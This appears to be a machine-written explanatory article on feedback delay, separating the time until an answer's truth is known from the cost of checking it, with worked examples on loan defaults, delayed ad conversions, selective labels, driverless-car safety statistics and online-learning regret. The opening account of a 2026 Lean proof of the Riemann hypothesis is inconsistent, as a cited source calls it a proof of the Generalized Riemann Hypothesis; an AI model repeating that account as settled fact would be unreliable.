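# Feedback delay: checking answers that are cheap to verify but slow to resolve

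## What feedback delay is and how it differs from the cost of checking

Feedback delay is the time between giving an answer and learning whether it was right. A weather forecaster waits a day, while a doctor who prescribes a new cancer drug may wait years. This delay differs from checking cost, which is the labour, money or computation a check uses once it is possible. Either can be large when the other is almost zero, although people often count the delay as part of how hard an answer is to check.

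Two claims can both be easy to check even if one can be checked within a day and the other only after decades. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. By the next day dozens of people had compiled it, several independent checking programs had accepted it, and Lean's users had certified it as correct, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A forecast that more than ten billion people will be alive in July 2056 will take a minute to check against a table of population figures, but nobody can check it until then.

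### Measuring the wait

The most exact definition of the wait comes from research on data streams, where a program classifies cases one after another as they come in and learns the true answers (the "labels") later. The field's term is verification latency. Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, define it by a subtraction:

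$$V(x, y) = T(y) - T(x)$$

Here $T(x)$ is the time the case arrives and $T(y)$ is the time its true label becomes available. The program predicts as soon as it has the case, so $V$ is the time between the prediction and the label becoming available.

Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification*, distinguish three cases by the size of the gap. With no delay, the label is there before the next case comes in. With a finite delay it comes later, either after a fixed interval or after one that varies at random. With an infinite delay it never comes. (Conventions differ slightly: Gomes and colleagues call a label immediate if it takes one unit of time, not zero.)

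An infinite delay can have causes that have little to do with time. A bank that turns down a loan applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels and Distribution Shifts*, keep the two matters apart by giving each its own factor. In their notation a label for case $k$ is usable at time $t$ only if

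$$k + \Delta_k \le t \quad \text{and} \quad A_k = 1$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the delay and $A_k$ records whether anyone ever supplies a label at all. Money can change $A_k$. The bank could set aside a budget to lend to a random few of the applicants it would otherwise reject, and so find out how they turn out. The same budget does nothing to $\Delta_k$, because a borrower who is going to default in month eleven still defaults in month eleven.

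Not everyone separates the two. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, fold the wait into the cost. Their cost of verifying a task is

$$c_H = w \cdot \frac{t_{fb}}{S}$$

where $w$ is the expert's wage, $S$ the expert's stock of experience and $t_{fb}$ the time the truth takes to show itself, which they put at milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. They do this deliberately. An investor is on the hook for the outcome until it arrives, so a long wait can make verification prohibitively expensive even where the active work is slight.

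The formula seems to give the right price for a firm deciding whether to release unchecked work, since an open liability is a real expense, but it is less useful for deciding what to do about the problem. It has no separate term for hours worked, so it treats an audit that takes an expert six months of full-time work the same as a result that takes six months to appear and a minute to read, although a second auditor would shorten only the audit. Catalini and colleagues also let experience reduce $t_{fb}$, because a seasoned expert can intuit or simulate how a slow task will end. That may well be valuable, but the expert is making another prediction, and the outcome still takes just as long to arrive.

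### Four combinations of cost and delay

Treating cost and delay as two axes gives four combinations.

| | Prompt answer | Late answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap check** | A formal proof | A forecast for 2056 |
| **Costly check** | Expert review of a long informal argument | A survival trial of a new drug |

A formal proof is cheap to verify in the sense that checking it takes little human attention. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports one mathematician's own check of the Lean files on university servers. The check compiled all 175,187 modules, listed the axioms the theorems rest on, replayed every module through Lean's core checker, and ran a second, independently written checker over nearly 1.5 million declarations. All four steps had finished without errors by 21 November. They took a good deal of computation, but hardly any of it needed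 a number theorist. Confirming that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis does need one, but most of that work was already done, because experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

An informal argument for the same theorem belongs in a different cell. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page human-written draft proof by Alessandro Masullo on the day Alpöge's proof came out. Everything a reader needed to judge the draft was on its pages from the first day, so only the work of checking stood between the reader and an answer. At ten pages a day, one careful reader would need 94 days, but readers using AI models reported problems within hours. A sound draft of that length would have taken longer, because finding a fault is less work than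 certifying that there is none. The answer came sooner because AI models made the checking faster.

Cheaper labour would not settle the forecast any sooner. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide registry of predictions, describes software that would collect official releases, sensor readings and news reports, cross-check them and compare them with each registered claim. The cost of checking each forecast could fall close to zero, but the software would still have to wait for the forecast's date. A drug trial that measures five-year survival is both expensive and slow to check, because clinics and follow-up need funding throughout and full results are not available until five years after the last patient joins.

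These cells classify individual questions rather than whole subjects. A single machine learning paper can raise the question of whether its code runs as described, which can be answered promptly, and the question of whether its idea was a good one, which may not be. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument among AI researchers that even peer review often fails to show how much a research idea will matter, and that only time and use can.

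### Telling waiting from work

A simple test separates delay from cost: would more money or more checkers bring the answer sooner? If so, at least part of what looks like delay is really work. Suppose the evidence needed for a check comes into existence after a wait $W$, the check then takes $L$ days of labour, and $n$ people share it evenly. The answer arrives after

$$W + \frac{L}{n}$$

For the 940-page draft, $W$ is zero and $L$ is 94 days, so ten readers could finish in a little over nine days. For the population forecast, $W$ is thirty years and $L$ is a minute, so the answer takes about thirty years however large $n$ is. Real work doesn't divide so evenly, since someone has to read chapter three before judging chapter four, but extra people still speed up checking the draft far more than checking the forecast.

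Many everyday delays combine checking work with waiting, so the test has to be applied to each part separately. Prati and de Faria give four examples of late labels: a bank confirms fraud after a dispute, a doctor confirms a diagnosis after laboratory results, a loan defaults months after the decision, and a forecast resolves after its horizon. A fraudulent payment is already fraudulent when the program classifies it, so extra staff on the disputes desk can shorten the wait. A patient's disease is also already present, and more technicians would clear the laboratory's queue, although a bacterial culture grows at its own pace. The loan default and the forecast event have not happened yet when the program makes its prediction.

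Running many checks in parallel produces more answers but doesn't shorten the wait for any of them. A registry that took in 1,000 thirty-year forecasts every year from 2026 would produce no scores until 2056, and then 1,000 a year, each for a forecast made thirty years earlier. By the time the first score came in, about 30,000 forecasts would be pending. Prati and de Faria give the same relation for a stream with one case per step, where labels that take $\lambda$ steps on average lead to an expected backlog of $\lambda$ cases. In computer engineering terms, a bigger registry has higher throughput (the number of jobs finished per hour) but the same latency (the time any one job takes).

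Asking for many forecasts of one event doesn't help either. If a thousand people predict the population in 2056, they all have to wait for the same figure to check their predictions.

### Scoring answers so that a system can learn from them

The distinction matters for AI because of how developers now train their strongest systems. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an automatic check instead of a person's opinion. In a year-end review quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes this method as the major new stage of training that language models gained in 2025, typically using mathematics and code puzzles.

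For example, a model makes eight attempts at an arithmetic problem, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. The three right attempts score 1 and the five wrong ones score 0, so the average is 0.375. One common method subtracts this average from each score, which gives the right attempts a training signal of +0.625 and the wrong ones −0.375. Training then makes the reasoning in the three right attempts more probable, and the model moves to the next problem. A test suite can serve as the answer key in programming, and Lean can do so in formal mathematics.

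A pass-or-fail check gives little information, even when it is instant. Educating Silicon's *Where is the world rich in feedback?* compares it to a yes/no oracle, because a "no" doesn't show how to get to a "yes". The result conveys at most one bit, however long the attempt took. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks that need more than a million tokens (the word fragments a model writes in) per attempt, which yield less than one bit per million tokens. It also cites the software developer Steve Newman, who points out that a model training on month-long projects would learn only one bit from each. A developer could run a thousand such projects in parallel and collect up to a thousand bits, but would still have to wait a month before making the first adjustment to the model.

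Forecasts need a different kind of score, because a forecaster who gives a probability is seldom simply right or wrong. The usual choice is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no event it is the squared gap between the probability and the result:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$ if it rains and $(0.7 - 0)^2 = 0.49$ if it stays dry.

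The score squares the gap between $p$ and $o$ because squaring rewards honesty. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance is 70%. Reporting 70% then gives an expected score of $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. Exaggerating to 90% gives $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.25$, which is worse. In general, someone who believes $q$ and reports $p$ expects a score of $(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$, which is smallest when $p = q$. Statisticians call any rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The gap without the square isn't one, because the same forecaster would do best by overstating the chance, with an expected score of 0.42 from reporting 70% and only 0.30 from claiming certainty.

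A program can use the Brier score to grade a forecast as mechanically as it grades an arithmetic answer. For a forecast of the population in 2056, though, it does not yet have the outcome $o$.

### How two well-known accounts of verifiability treat time

Two lists of conditions have shaped how people in AI talk about which tasks a system can learn this way. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and gives five properties that make it so:

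1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking any given solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem.

The population forecast does well on most of these. The truth is about as objective as official statistics get, and a program can grade a million forecasts together and rank them by Brier score. Any single forecast is noisy, since a well-judged 70% still misses three times in ten, but averaging over many questions largely fixes that. Whether the forecast is "fast to verify" depends on what the phrase means. If it means that checking takes only a few seconds of work, the forecast passes, and Wei's law implies that training AI on thirty-year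 forecasts should be easy. If it means that the result arrives within seconds of the answer, the forecast fails because the outcome is decades away, and the 940-page proof fails because checking it takes so much work.

Wei probably has elapsed time at least partly in mind, since the essay says the digital world progresses faster than the physical one because iteration is faster. But its examples mix elapsed time with labour. Among tasks that take longer to verify than to propose, it lists both fact-checking an essay and testing a diet of bison and broccoli, which would take years. Adding more people would speed up the fact-checking but not the diet test. Wei also suggests making tasks more verifiable by preparing an answer key or good test cases beforehand. This reduces the labour of checking but not the delay, because nobody can write an answer key now for what will happen in 2056.

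Karpathy has a shorter list of conditions for a system to "practice" a task, in a passage that Willison (2025) posted on 16 November. The environment must be resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (some automated process can reward any specific attempt). A language model can write a thousand forecasts about 2056 in minutes, starting afresh each time, and an automated process for rewarding them is easy to specify. The wording doesn't limit when the reward has to come. One could answer that an attempt ends only when its reward arrives, which would make the forecasts hopelessly inefficient, and the word "practice" does suggest something like this. But then "efficient" has to cover both the resources an attempt uses and the wait for its result, which Wei's "fast" also combines.

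Some later work leaves the same gap. *The Verification Horizon*, a study of rewards for AI systems that write code, grades verification signals by scalability, faithfulness and robustness. A signal that takes thirty years to arrive could score well on all three. Educating Silicon comes closest to filling the gap, plotting areas of activity by how fast and how cheap their feedback is. Its discussion ranges from games, where feedback is quick and nearly free, to the physical world, where data costs more and takes longer to arrive. Cost and delay rise together across this range, and the discussion does not cover feedback that is cheap but slow.

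## Measuring how late the answers come in a domain

You can measure feedback delay by listing the dates between a decision and the day someone can act on its result. For example, a bank approves a loan on 1 January, and the borrower stops paying at the end of July. The bank counts a loan as in default after three missed payments, so it records the default at the end of October. During November, an analyst matches the default to the version of the scoring program that approved the loan. The team that maintains the program gets a report at the end of January, thirteen months after the decision.

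### Four waits inside one delay

Those thirteen months contain four separate waits:

| Wait | Ends when | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | the event happens | 7 months |
| Recording | someone enters it in a record | 3 months |
| Tracing | someone links it to the decision behind it | 1 month |
| Reporting | it reaches someone who can change the system | 2 months |

Verification latency ends when the label arrives, so it excludes the reporting wait. A bank that measured only verification latency would calculate its delay as eleven months.

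The wait for the outcome depends on the borrower, but the other six months depend on the bank's own routines. Recording is often slow because people do it in batches. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, describe a factory where samples pile up until an expert makes an infrequent visit to label them. If the expert comes every four weeks and faults occur evenly, a fault waits two weeks on average for its label. Weekly visits would cut that to half a week. Some slow rules have a purpose, though. If the bank declared a default after one missed payment, it would include some borrowers who later catch up, so it would be measuring something else.

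Tracing gets faster if the bank stores the program's version and the applicant's data with every decision. Without such a log, tracing can be the hardest part. Engineers who find a crack in a forty-year-old bridge, for example, have to work out whether the design, the steel or the maintenance caused it. Switching from quarterly to monthly reports may be enough to shorten the reporting wait.

Changing the routine can't shorten the wait for an outcome. The only way around the wait is to measure something earlier, as engineers do in accelerated tests of materials, and hope that the early measurement predicts the real outcome.

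### Describing the delay as a distribution

A single average describes most delays badly. Suppose ten people buy a product after seeing an advertisement, nine of them within an hour and one after thirty days. The average delay is about three days, although nobody bought anything on the third day. A curve showing the share of eventual outcomes known after each waiting time is more useful. It shows the median delay and the time by which 90% of those outcomes are known. The share of outcomes that never arrive needs a separate figure.

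Delays can vary widely even within one business. In online retail, Su, Zhang and colleagues report that the time from a click to a purchase ranges from seconds to weeks. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (Gao and Yang, 2022) reports that clicks often come within minutes of an advertisement, while purchases may take thirty days. The wait varies less for flights. Prati and de Faria used each flight's scheduled duration as the time needed to learn whether it was late, and got a mean of 132 minutes and a maximum of 655.

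The curve has to come from cases old enough that nearly all their outcomes are known. A curve drawn from recent cases will be wrong because it misses the outcomes that take longest to arrive, just as a default rate calculated from recent loans misses the later defaults.

### Immature outcomes

The commonest error in measuring a slow domain is to count every case that has not failed yet as a success. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans a month, and 60 of each 1,000 eventually default, five in each of the first twelve months. After half a year the bank has six monthly cohorts, aged one to six months. The youngest has produced 5 defaults and the oldest 30, so the bank counts

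$$5 + 10 + 15 + 20 + 25 + 30 = 105$$

defaults among 6,000 loans. That is a rate of 1.75%, when the true rate is 6%. The other 255 defaults are on their way, and for now those loans look like good ones. They are immature outcomes: cases that show no failure yet but are too young to count as successes.

The correction is to divide by the matured share, which is the fraction of eventual defaults that should have appeared by now. A cohort aged one month has had 1/12 of its defaults and a cohort aged six months has had 6/12. The average over the six cohorts is 3.5/12, or about 29%, and

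$$\frac{1.75\%}{3.5/12} = 6\%$$

The average has to be weighted by cohort size when the cohorts differ in size. A fast-growing lender makes a larger error because a larger share of its loans is recent. If lending had doubled every month, the observed rate would have been only 0.95%.

Immature cases also make the delay look too short. The 105 defaults recorded so far happened in month 2.7 on average, but the average for all 360 that will eventually occur is month 6.5. A bank that estimated its delay from the 105 would think its loans mature faster than they do, and would then correct its default rate by too little.

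Even with the right curve, the youngest cohorts add a lot of noise. The one-month cohort should show 5 defaults, but it could easily show 3 or 7, and multiplying by twelve turns those into forecasts of 36 or 84. Pooling the cohorts before dividing, as above, avoids most of this noise.

The correction fails if the delay changes. Suppose the bank gives new borrowers a three-month payment holiday, and the same 60 defaults per 1,000 now fall evenly in months four to twelve. The six cohorts would show 40 defaults instead of 105. Dividing by the old matured share would give a default rate of 2.3% instead of the true 6%, and the bank would probably conclude, wrongly, that the payment holiday had greatly reduced defaults.

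Dividing by the matured share also fails when some labels never arrive. If cardholders never notice a quarter of all card fraud, a true fraud rate of 6% will look like 4.5% even after the correction, no matter how much time passes.

### Chapelle's model of late purchases

One standard correction for individual cases comes from online advertising, where companies predict which users will "convert", usually by buying something. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) covers conversions that happen up to a month after the advertisement. A company that waits the full month trains its system on stale data, but if it trains immediately, it labels many future buyers as non-buyers.

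Chapelle adds a second model, which predicts how long a conversion takes. If a user has gone without buying for longer than the predicted delay, the user counts as a real non-buyer. If it is too early to tell, the case should have little or no influence on training. Bayes' rule shows how the two models combine. Let $p$ be the chance that a case will ever convert, and $S(a)$ the share of eventual conversions that come later than age $a$. A case that has not converted by age $a$ will still do so with probability

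$$\frac{p\,S(a)}{1 - p + p\,S(a)}$$

The same formula works for the loans above, with default in place of purchase, and it doesn't require a date on which a loan turns from "unknown" to "good". A loan with no default after one month still has a 5.5% chance of defaulting. That chance falls to 3.1% after six months and 0.5% after eleven.

In practice neither $p$ nor $S$ is known, so Chapelle's method estimates both from the same data. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, describe this type of method as a joint model of whether a conversion has appeared and how long it took. Its weak point is the shape of the delay curve, because a model with the wrong curve can misclassify slow buyers as non-buyers. Chapelle assumes an exponential curve, in which an eventual buyer who has not yet bought is equally likely to buy on any given day. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and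 colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, report that real delays differ between advertisers, have long tails, often fit no standard family of curves and can change over time.

### Selective feedback

Selective feedback, where a decision determines which outcomes anyone can see, can make a good system look bad. For example, a lender can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

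Suppose 100 applicants would default if they got a loan. The bank's program refuses 70 of them and approves 30, so its recall (the share of bad loans it catches) is 70%. To check the program, the bank lends to a random tenth of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. It then sees 37 defaults, 30 that the program missed and 7 that it caught, so measured recall is 7/37, or 19%. The bank can correct this by counting each of the 7 ten times, since each stands for ten refused applicants, which brings recall back to 70/100.

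Prati and de Faria tested this on a simulated credit stream with the same 10% audit. Over 200 runs, recall measured from the visible cases alone was 0.43 too low on average. Weighting the audited cases reduced the average error to 0.03, although the estimates varied a lot between runs. A second method fills in each missing outcome with the program's probability, adjusted to match known results. Its average error was 0.01, and its estimates varied much less between runs.

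The second method did worse on real card transactions when labels were also late. It underestimated recall by 0.01 with audits but no delay, and by 0.14 with a delay averaging 300 transactions. Weighting stayed accurate in both cases, but it requires each case's exact chance of being audited. Prati and de Faria knew that chance because they had simulated the audits. In another simulation, the audits reached 30% of the flagged cases that were truly bad and only 5% of the others, as might happen if reviewers followed their hunches. Weights that ignored this difference overstated recall by 0.23. A bank that audits refused applicants should therefore pick them at random and record each applicant's chance of being picked.

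Selective feedback also hides wrongful refusals, because a good customer the bank turns away leaves no repayment record. On the card transactions, the estimated share of honest payments that the program let through was 0.22 too high when calculated from only the visible cases.

A related problem is that one kind of outcome can take longer to confirm than the other. Prati and de Faria simulated a stream in which positive cases got their labels after 60 steps and negative cases after 5. In one run, measured recall was 0.859 and true recall was 0.711. The gap is more likely due to chance than to the delay, since the measure used a small number of older positives. On a different simulated stream with a similar delay, the average error over 200 runs was only 0.003. Prati and de Faria attribute the gap to the surplus of early negatives, but recall counts only positives, so the surplus cannot change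 it directly. The surplus does distort figures that count both groups, such as the share of payments that are fraudulent.

### Comparing the delay with the pace of change

The same delay can be harmless in one domain and serious in another, depending on how fast the domain changes. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, tested 15 learning programs on six real datasets and held back the labels by up to 1% of each dataset's length. Their score combines the share of common cases and the share of rare cases that a program gets right:

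$$G = \sqrt{R_0 \cdot R_1}$$

A program that ignores the rare cases scores zero. Scores on card fraud and credit applications hardly changed as the labels came later. Scores on electricity prices dropped sharply at the shortest delay and then levelled off. Several programs lost more than half their score on a dataset of forest types.

The number of changes in a dataset did not predict the loss from delay. A standard detector found 74 changes in a stream of insect recordings, where delay did almost no harm, and 45 in the forest data, where it did the most. The loss seems to depend on whether a change alters which answer is right. Prati and de Faria note that the forest file runs in geographic order, so the loss there reflects how forests differ from place to place rather than how they change over the years.

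Other work from 2026 also reports that performance falls with delay on average. Prati and de Faria cite a study by Parreira and Prati in which performance fell as latency rose, over eleven datasets and seven levels of delay. In *The Window Dilemma* (2026), two methods that learn continuously lost some accuracy when trained on delayed labels. Averages like these hide the datasets on which delay had no effect, so a delay in days is hard to interpret without knowing how long the domain takes to change. Awad and Sengar compare the two on simulated data by dividing the delay by the duration of the change, and they found that performance fell as this ratio rose. At a ratio of 0.25, a label arrives while the old pattern still largely holds, but at 2 the old pattern is gone by the time the label arrives.

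A program can recover some of this loss by revising its prediction for a case as labels for earlier cases arrive. On the forest data, revision raised several programs' scores by more than 0.15. On the credit applications, it changed scores by at most 0.01 because there was almost no loss to recover. Revision only helps while the decision can still be changed, and a bank can't take back a loan it has paid out.

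Late labels also make the pace of change hard to measure. Castellani and colleagues found that detectors relying on labelled errors either missed a change or detected it only after the program had adapted. A detector that monitored the incoming data, without labels, found the changes promptly.

### Rare failures as a form of delay

An answer can also come late because the outcome is rare. People learn of a fatal car crash almost at once, but driverless cars must be driven a great many miles to show that they cause few fatal crashes. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many miles are needed.

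They started from the human record in the United States, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car's fatality rate per mile is $F$, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is $(1-F)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than a human driver, its developer needs enough clean miles that a car with the human rate would have had at most a 5% chance of matching them:

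$$(1-F)^n \le 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)}$$

With $F = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ this gives about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need 12.5 years.

A fleet of 1,000 cars would need only fifteen months, so money can shorten this wait, unlike the wait for a population figure in 2056. But a bigger fleet also puts more people at risk before the answer is known. A larger sample doesn't help with failures that come with age, because we learn little about a bridge's fiftieth year by watching a thousand new bridges for one year.

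The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also give a formula for tests with failures, under which one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles and two raise it to about 578 million. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the fleet of 100. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates in the billions for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275 million figure does not use that approximation.

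Claims about injuries are testable much sooner. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 71 times the fatality rate, so the same formula requires only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury. The fleet of 100 cars would cover that in 65 days.

By October 2023, the robotaxi company Waymo's cars had driven 7.14 million miles with no human driver. Kusano et al. (2023) found that 0.6 of its vehicles were in injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 4 vehicles for Waymo, where human drivers would have had 20. If Waymo's cars had been only as safe as human drivers, the chance of so few would have been roughly 1 in 60,000. At the human fatality rate, the expected number of deaths over the same distance is only 0.08, so an absence of deaths would not have shown whether Waymo's cars were safer.

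The early injury result has held up. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that, in the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The 2023 figure was 80%, based on less than a thirtieth as many miles.

For deaths, even 270 million miles is borderline. A fleet with no deaths would need 275 million miles at the 2013 fatality rate, but only 250 million at the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. With a single death, 270 million miles would be well short of the requirement at either rate. Both rates also cover every kind of American road, whereas Waymo has driven mainly in cities.

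Rarity, late labels and selective feedback often occur together, and Prati and de Faria derive a formula that covers all three. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one confirmed failure, an evaluator must look back over

$$N \ge \Delta + \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1 - pb)}$$

cases, where $\Delta$ is the delay counted in cases, $p$ the failure rate and $b$ the share of cases that ever get a label. With no delay and every case labelled, this is Kalra and Paddock's formula. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and labels come 5,000 payments late, the evaluator needs about 8,000 payments. If only a tenth of payments ever get a label, the number rises to about 35,000.

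Both formulas assume that failures occur independently, so they give optimistic results when failures come in bursts. Prati and de Faria simulated a rare event that made up about 8% of cases but arrived in clusters. In their simulation, 58% of 60-case windows contained no events, compared with fewer than 1% if the events had been independent. Crashes could also cluster, for example after a faulty software update or in the first snow of a winter. A long clean record in ordinary conditions would then be weaker evidence than if crashes were independent.

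### Typical delays in eight domains

In the table, a delay is short if it is under about a day, medium if it is under a year, and long otherwise. The two driving entries assume the fleet of 100 cars and no failures.

| Domain | Typical delay | Grade | Main cause of the delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click on an advertisement | Minutes | Short | Outcome | Gao and Yang |
| Whether a flight is late | About 2 hours | Short | Outcome | Prati and de Faria |
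| Computer-checked proof | About a day | Short | Checking work | Lean and Mathlib communities |
| Purchase after an advertisement | Up to a month | Medium | Outcome | *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* |
| Card fraud | Weeks | Medium | Recording | Prati and de Faria |
| Injury rate of a driverless car | 65 days | Medium | Rarity | Calculated from Kalra and Paddock |
| Loan default | Months | Medium | Outcome | Prati and de Faria |
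| Fatality rate of a driverless car | 12.5 years | Long | Rarity | Kalra and Paddock |

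## What delay does to learning

A late outcome makes learning harder in three ways. The learner gets fewer rounds of correction. Someone who waits a year for each result can apply only about forty lessons in a working life. The result may also reflect conditions that have since changed, or an AI system that a newer one has replaced. Finally, the learner makes many other decisions during the wait, so it can be hard to tell which decision caused the result.

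### Fewer rounds of correction

Online learning is the study of programs that learn while they make decisions. Researchers in this field measure the cost of slow correction as regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) - \min_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a)$$

Here $a_t$ is the learner's choice in round $t$, and $\ell_t(a)$ is the loss from choice $a$ in that round. For example, a farmer decides each morning which of two weather services to trust. Over 10,000 mornings, the better service is wrong 2,000 times, while the farmer, who switches between them, is wrong 2,100 times. The farmer's regret is 100.

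When each result arrives before the next decision, good methods typically keep total regret over $T$ rounds on the order of $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants, that is 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and the regret per round falls as $T$ grows.

Suppose each result arrives $d$ rounds late. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) builds on a technique that Weinberger and Ordentlich published in 2002. The learner runs $d+1$ copies of a method designed for prompt results, and the copies take turns. If $d = 99$, the first copy decides in rounds 1, 101, 201 and so on, and the second in rounds 2, 102, 202 and so on. The result of round 1 arrives before round 101 begins, so each copy has its previous result when it decides again.

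Each copy plays $T/(d+1)$ rounds and has a regret of about $\sqrt{T/(d+1)}$. Adding up the copies gives

$$(d+1)\sqrt{\frac{T}{d+1}} = \sqrt{(d+1)\,T}$$

The true regret can't exceed this sum, because the sum compares each copy with the best choice for its own rounds, and together those choices do at least as well as any single choice used for every round.

With $T = 10{,}000$ and $d = 99$, each of the 100 copies plays 100 rounds and has a regret of 10, so the total is 1,000 instead of 100. The learner would need a million rounds to get back to a regret of 0.01 per round.

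In the worst case, no method does much better than running 100 copies that share nothing. The proof in *Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (2017) divides the rounds into blocks as long as the delay. One coin toss decides which choice wins throughout a block, and the learner can't see the result until the block is over. Over 100 blocks of 100 rounds, any learner wins about 50 blocks on average. By luck, one of the two fixed choices usually wins four or five more blocks than that. This is a gap of 400 to 500 rounds, the same order of magnitude as the bound of 1,000.

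Delay does much less harm when the world is stable. Joulani and colleagues show that if the results are independent draws from a fixed distribution, delay adds to regret instead of multiplying it:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le \mathbb{E}[R_T^{\text{prompt}}] + \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[G_i]$$

In this formula, $R_T^{\text{prompt}}$ is the regret without delay, $\Delta_i$ is how much worse option $i$ is on average than the best option, and $G_i$ is the largest number of results for option $i$ pending at any one time. With two options, losses between 0 and 1, and a delay of 99 rounds, the extra regret is at most 99. The total for 10,000 rounds is about 200, compared with 1,000 in the worst case.

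The method behind this result stores late feedback in a separate queue for each option. When the learner is due to try an option, it uses stored feedback if there is any. If the environment doesn't change, old feedback is as informative as new, so the learner loses only the rounds when the queue is empty and it has to repeat the same option while it waits.

Joulani and colleagues call the two settings stochastic and adversarial. Their proof that the multiplying effect is unavoidable covers only learners that see how every option would have done. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) later proved a lower bound for arbitrary delays that also covers learners that see only the result of their own choice. Most real domains probably lie between the two settings. A drug's cure rate may hold steady for years, while fraudsters change their methods once a bank starts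 to catch them.

### Delays that keep growing

These results assume that the delay has an upper limit, or at least a finite average. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, study delays that can grow without limit. Their motivating example is a program that uses the results of smaller computations to predict the results of computations too large to run.

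They prove that in this setting even a perfect forecaster can have high regret. In their example, the forecaster makes one prediction about a fair coin toss, then ten about a second toss, a hundred about a third, and so on. It learns the result of each toss only after making all its predictions about that toss. The best possible prediction is always 50%, which gives a loss of 0.25 per round under the Brier score.

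A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty sometimes does better than the honest forecaster. The latest coin accounts for more than nine tenths of all the rounds so far, so whenever it lands heads, the gambler's average loss is below 0.1 and the honest forecaster's regret is at least 0.15 per round. The next tails puts the forecaster ahead again, but these swings never shrink to zero. If the comparison also includes a gambler who always predicts tails, no forecaster's regret per round can converge to zero.

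The honest forecaster has made no mistake here. Regret is misleading because most of the score depends on a single toss. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore compare forecasters only on a sparse series of predictions, each made after the previous result arrived. They prove that an algorithm using this comparison eventually predicts as well as any forecaster in its pool that gives the true probabilities, as long as every outcome it predicts is eventually revealed.

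The guarantee is weak in practice because it does not apply when every forecaster in the pool is slightly wrong, and because the algorithm may take an enormous time to converge. In the coin example, each toss allows only one fair comparison, so twenty comparisons need more than ten billion billion predictions. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical and their time bounds as very weak.

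### Large batches of stable questions

A long delay does little harm to learning when the learner has many independent questions and the answers follow a stable pattern. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 one-year loans on the same day and sees no results until the year is over. The worst-case bound is useless here because, with $d + 1 = T$, it allows the bank to be wrong every time. But at the end of the year the bank gets all 10,000 results at once. If the true default rate is 6% and the loans are independent, the bank can estimate the rate to within about half a percentage point. It has waited a year and may have lost money on bad loans, but the results are as informative as if they had come in daily.

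Both conditions matter. A recession makes many borrowers default together, so their results are not independent. If any two loans have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ loans are only as informative about the average default rate as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

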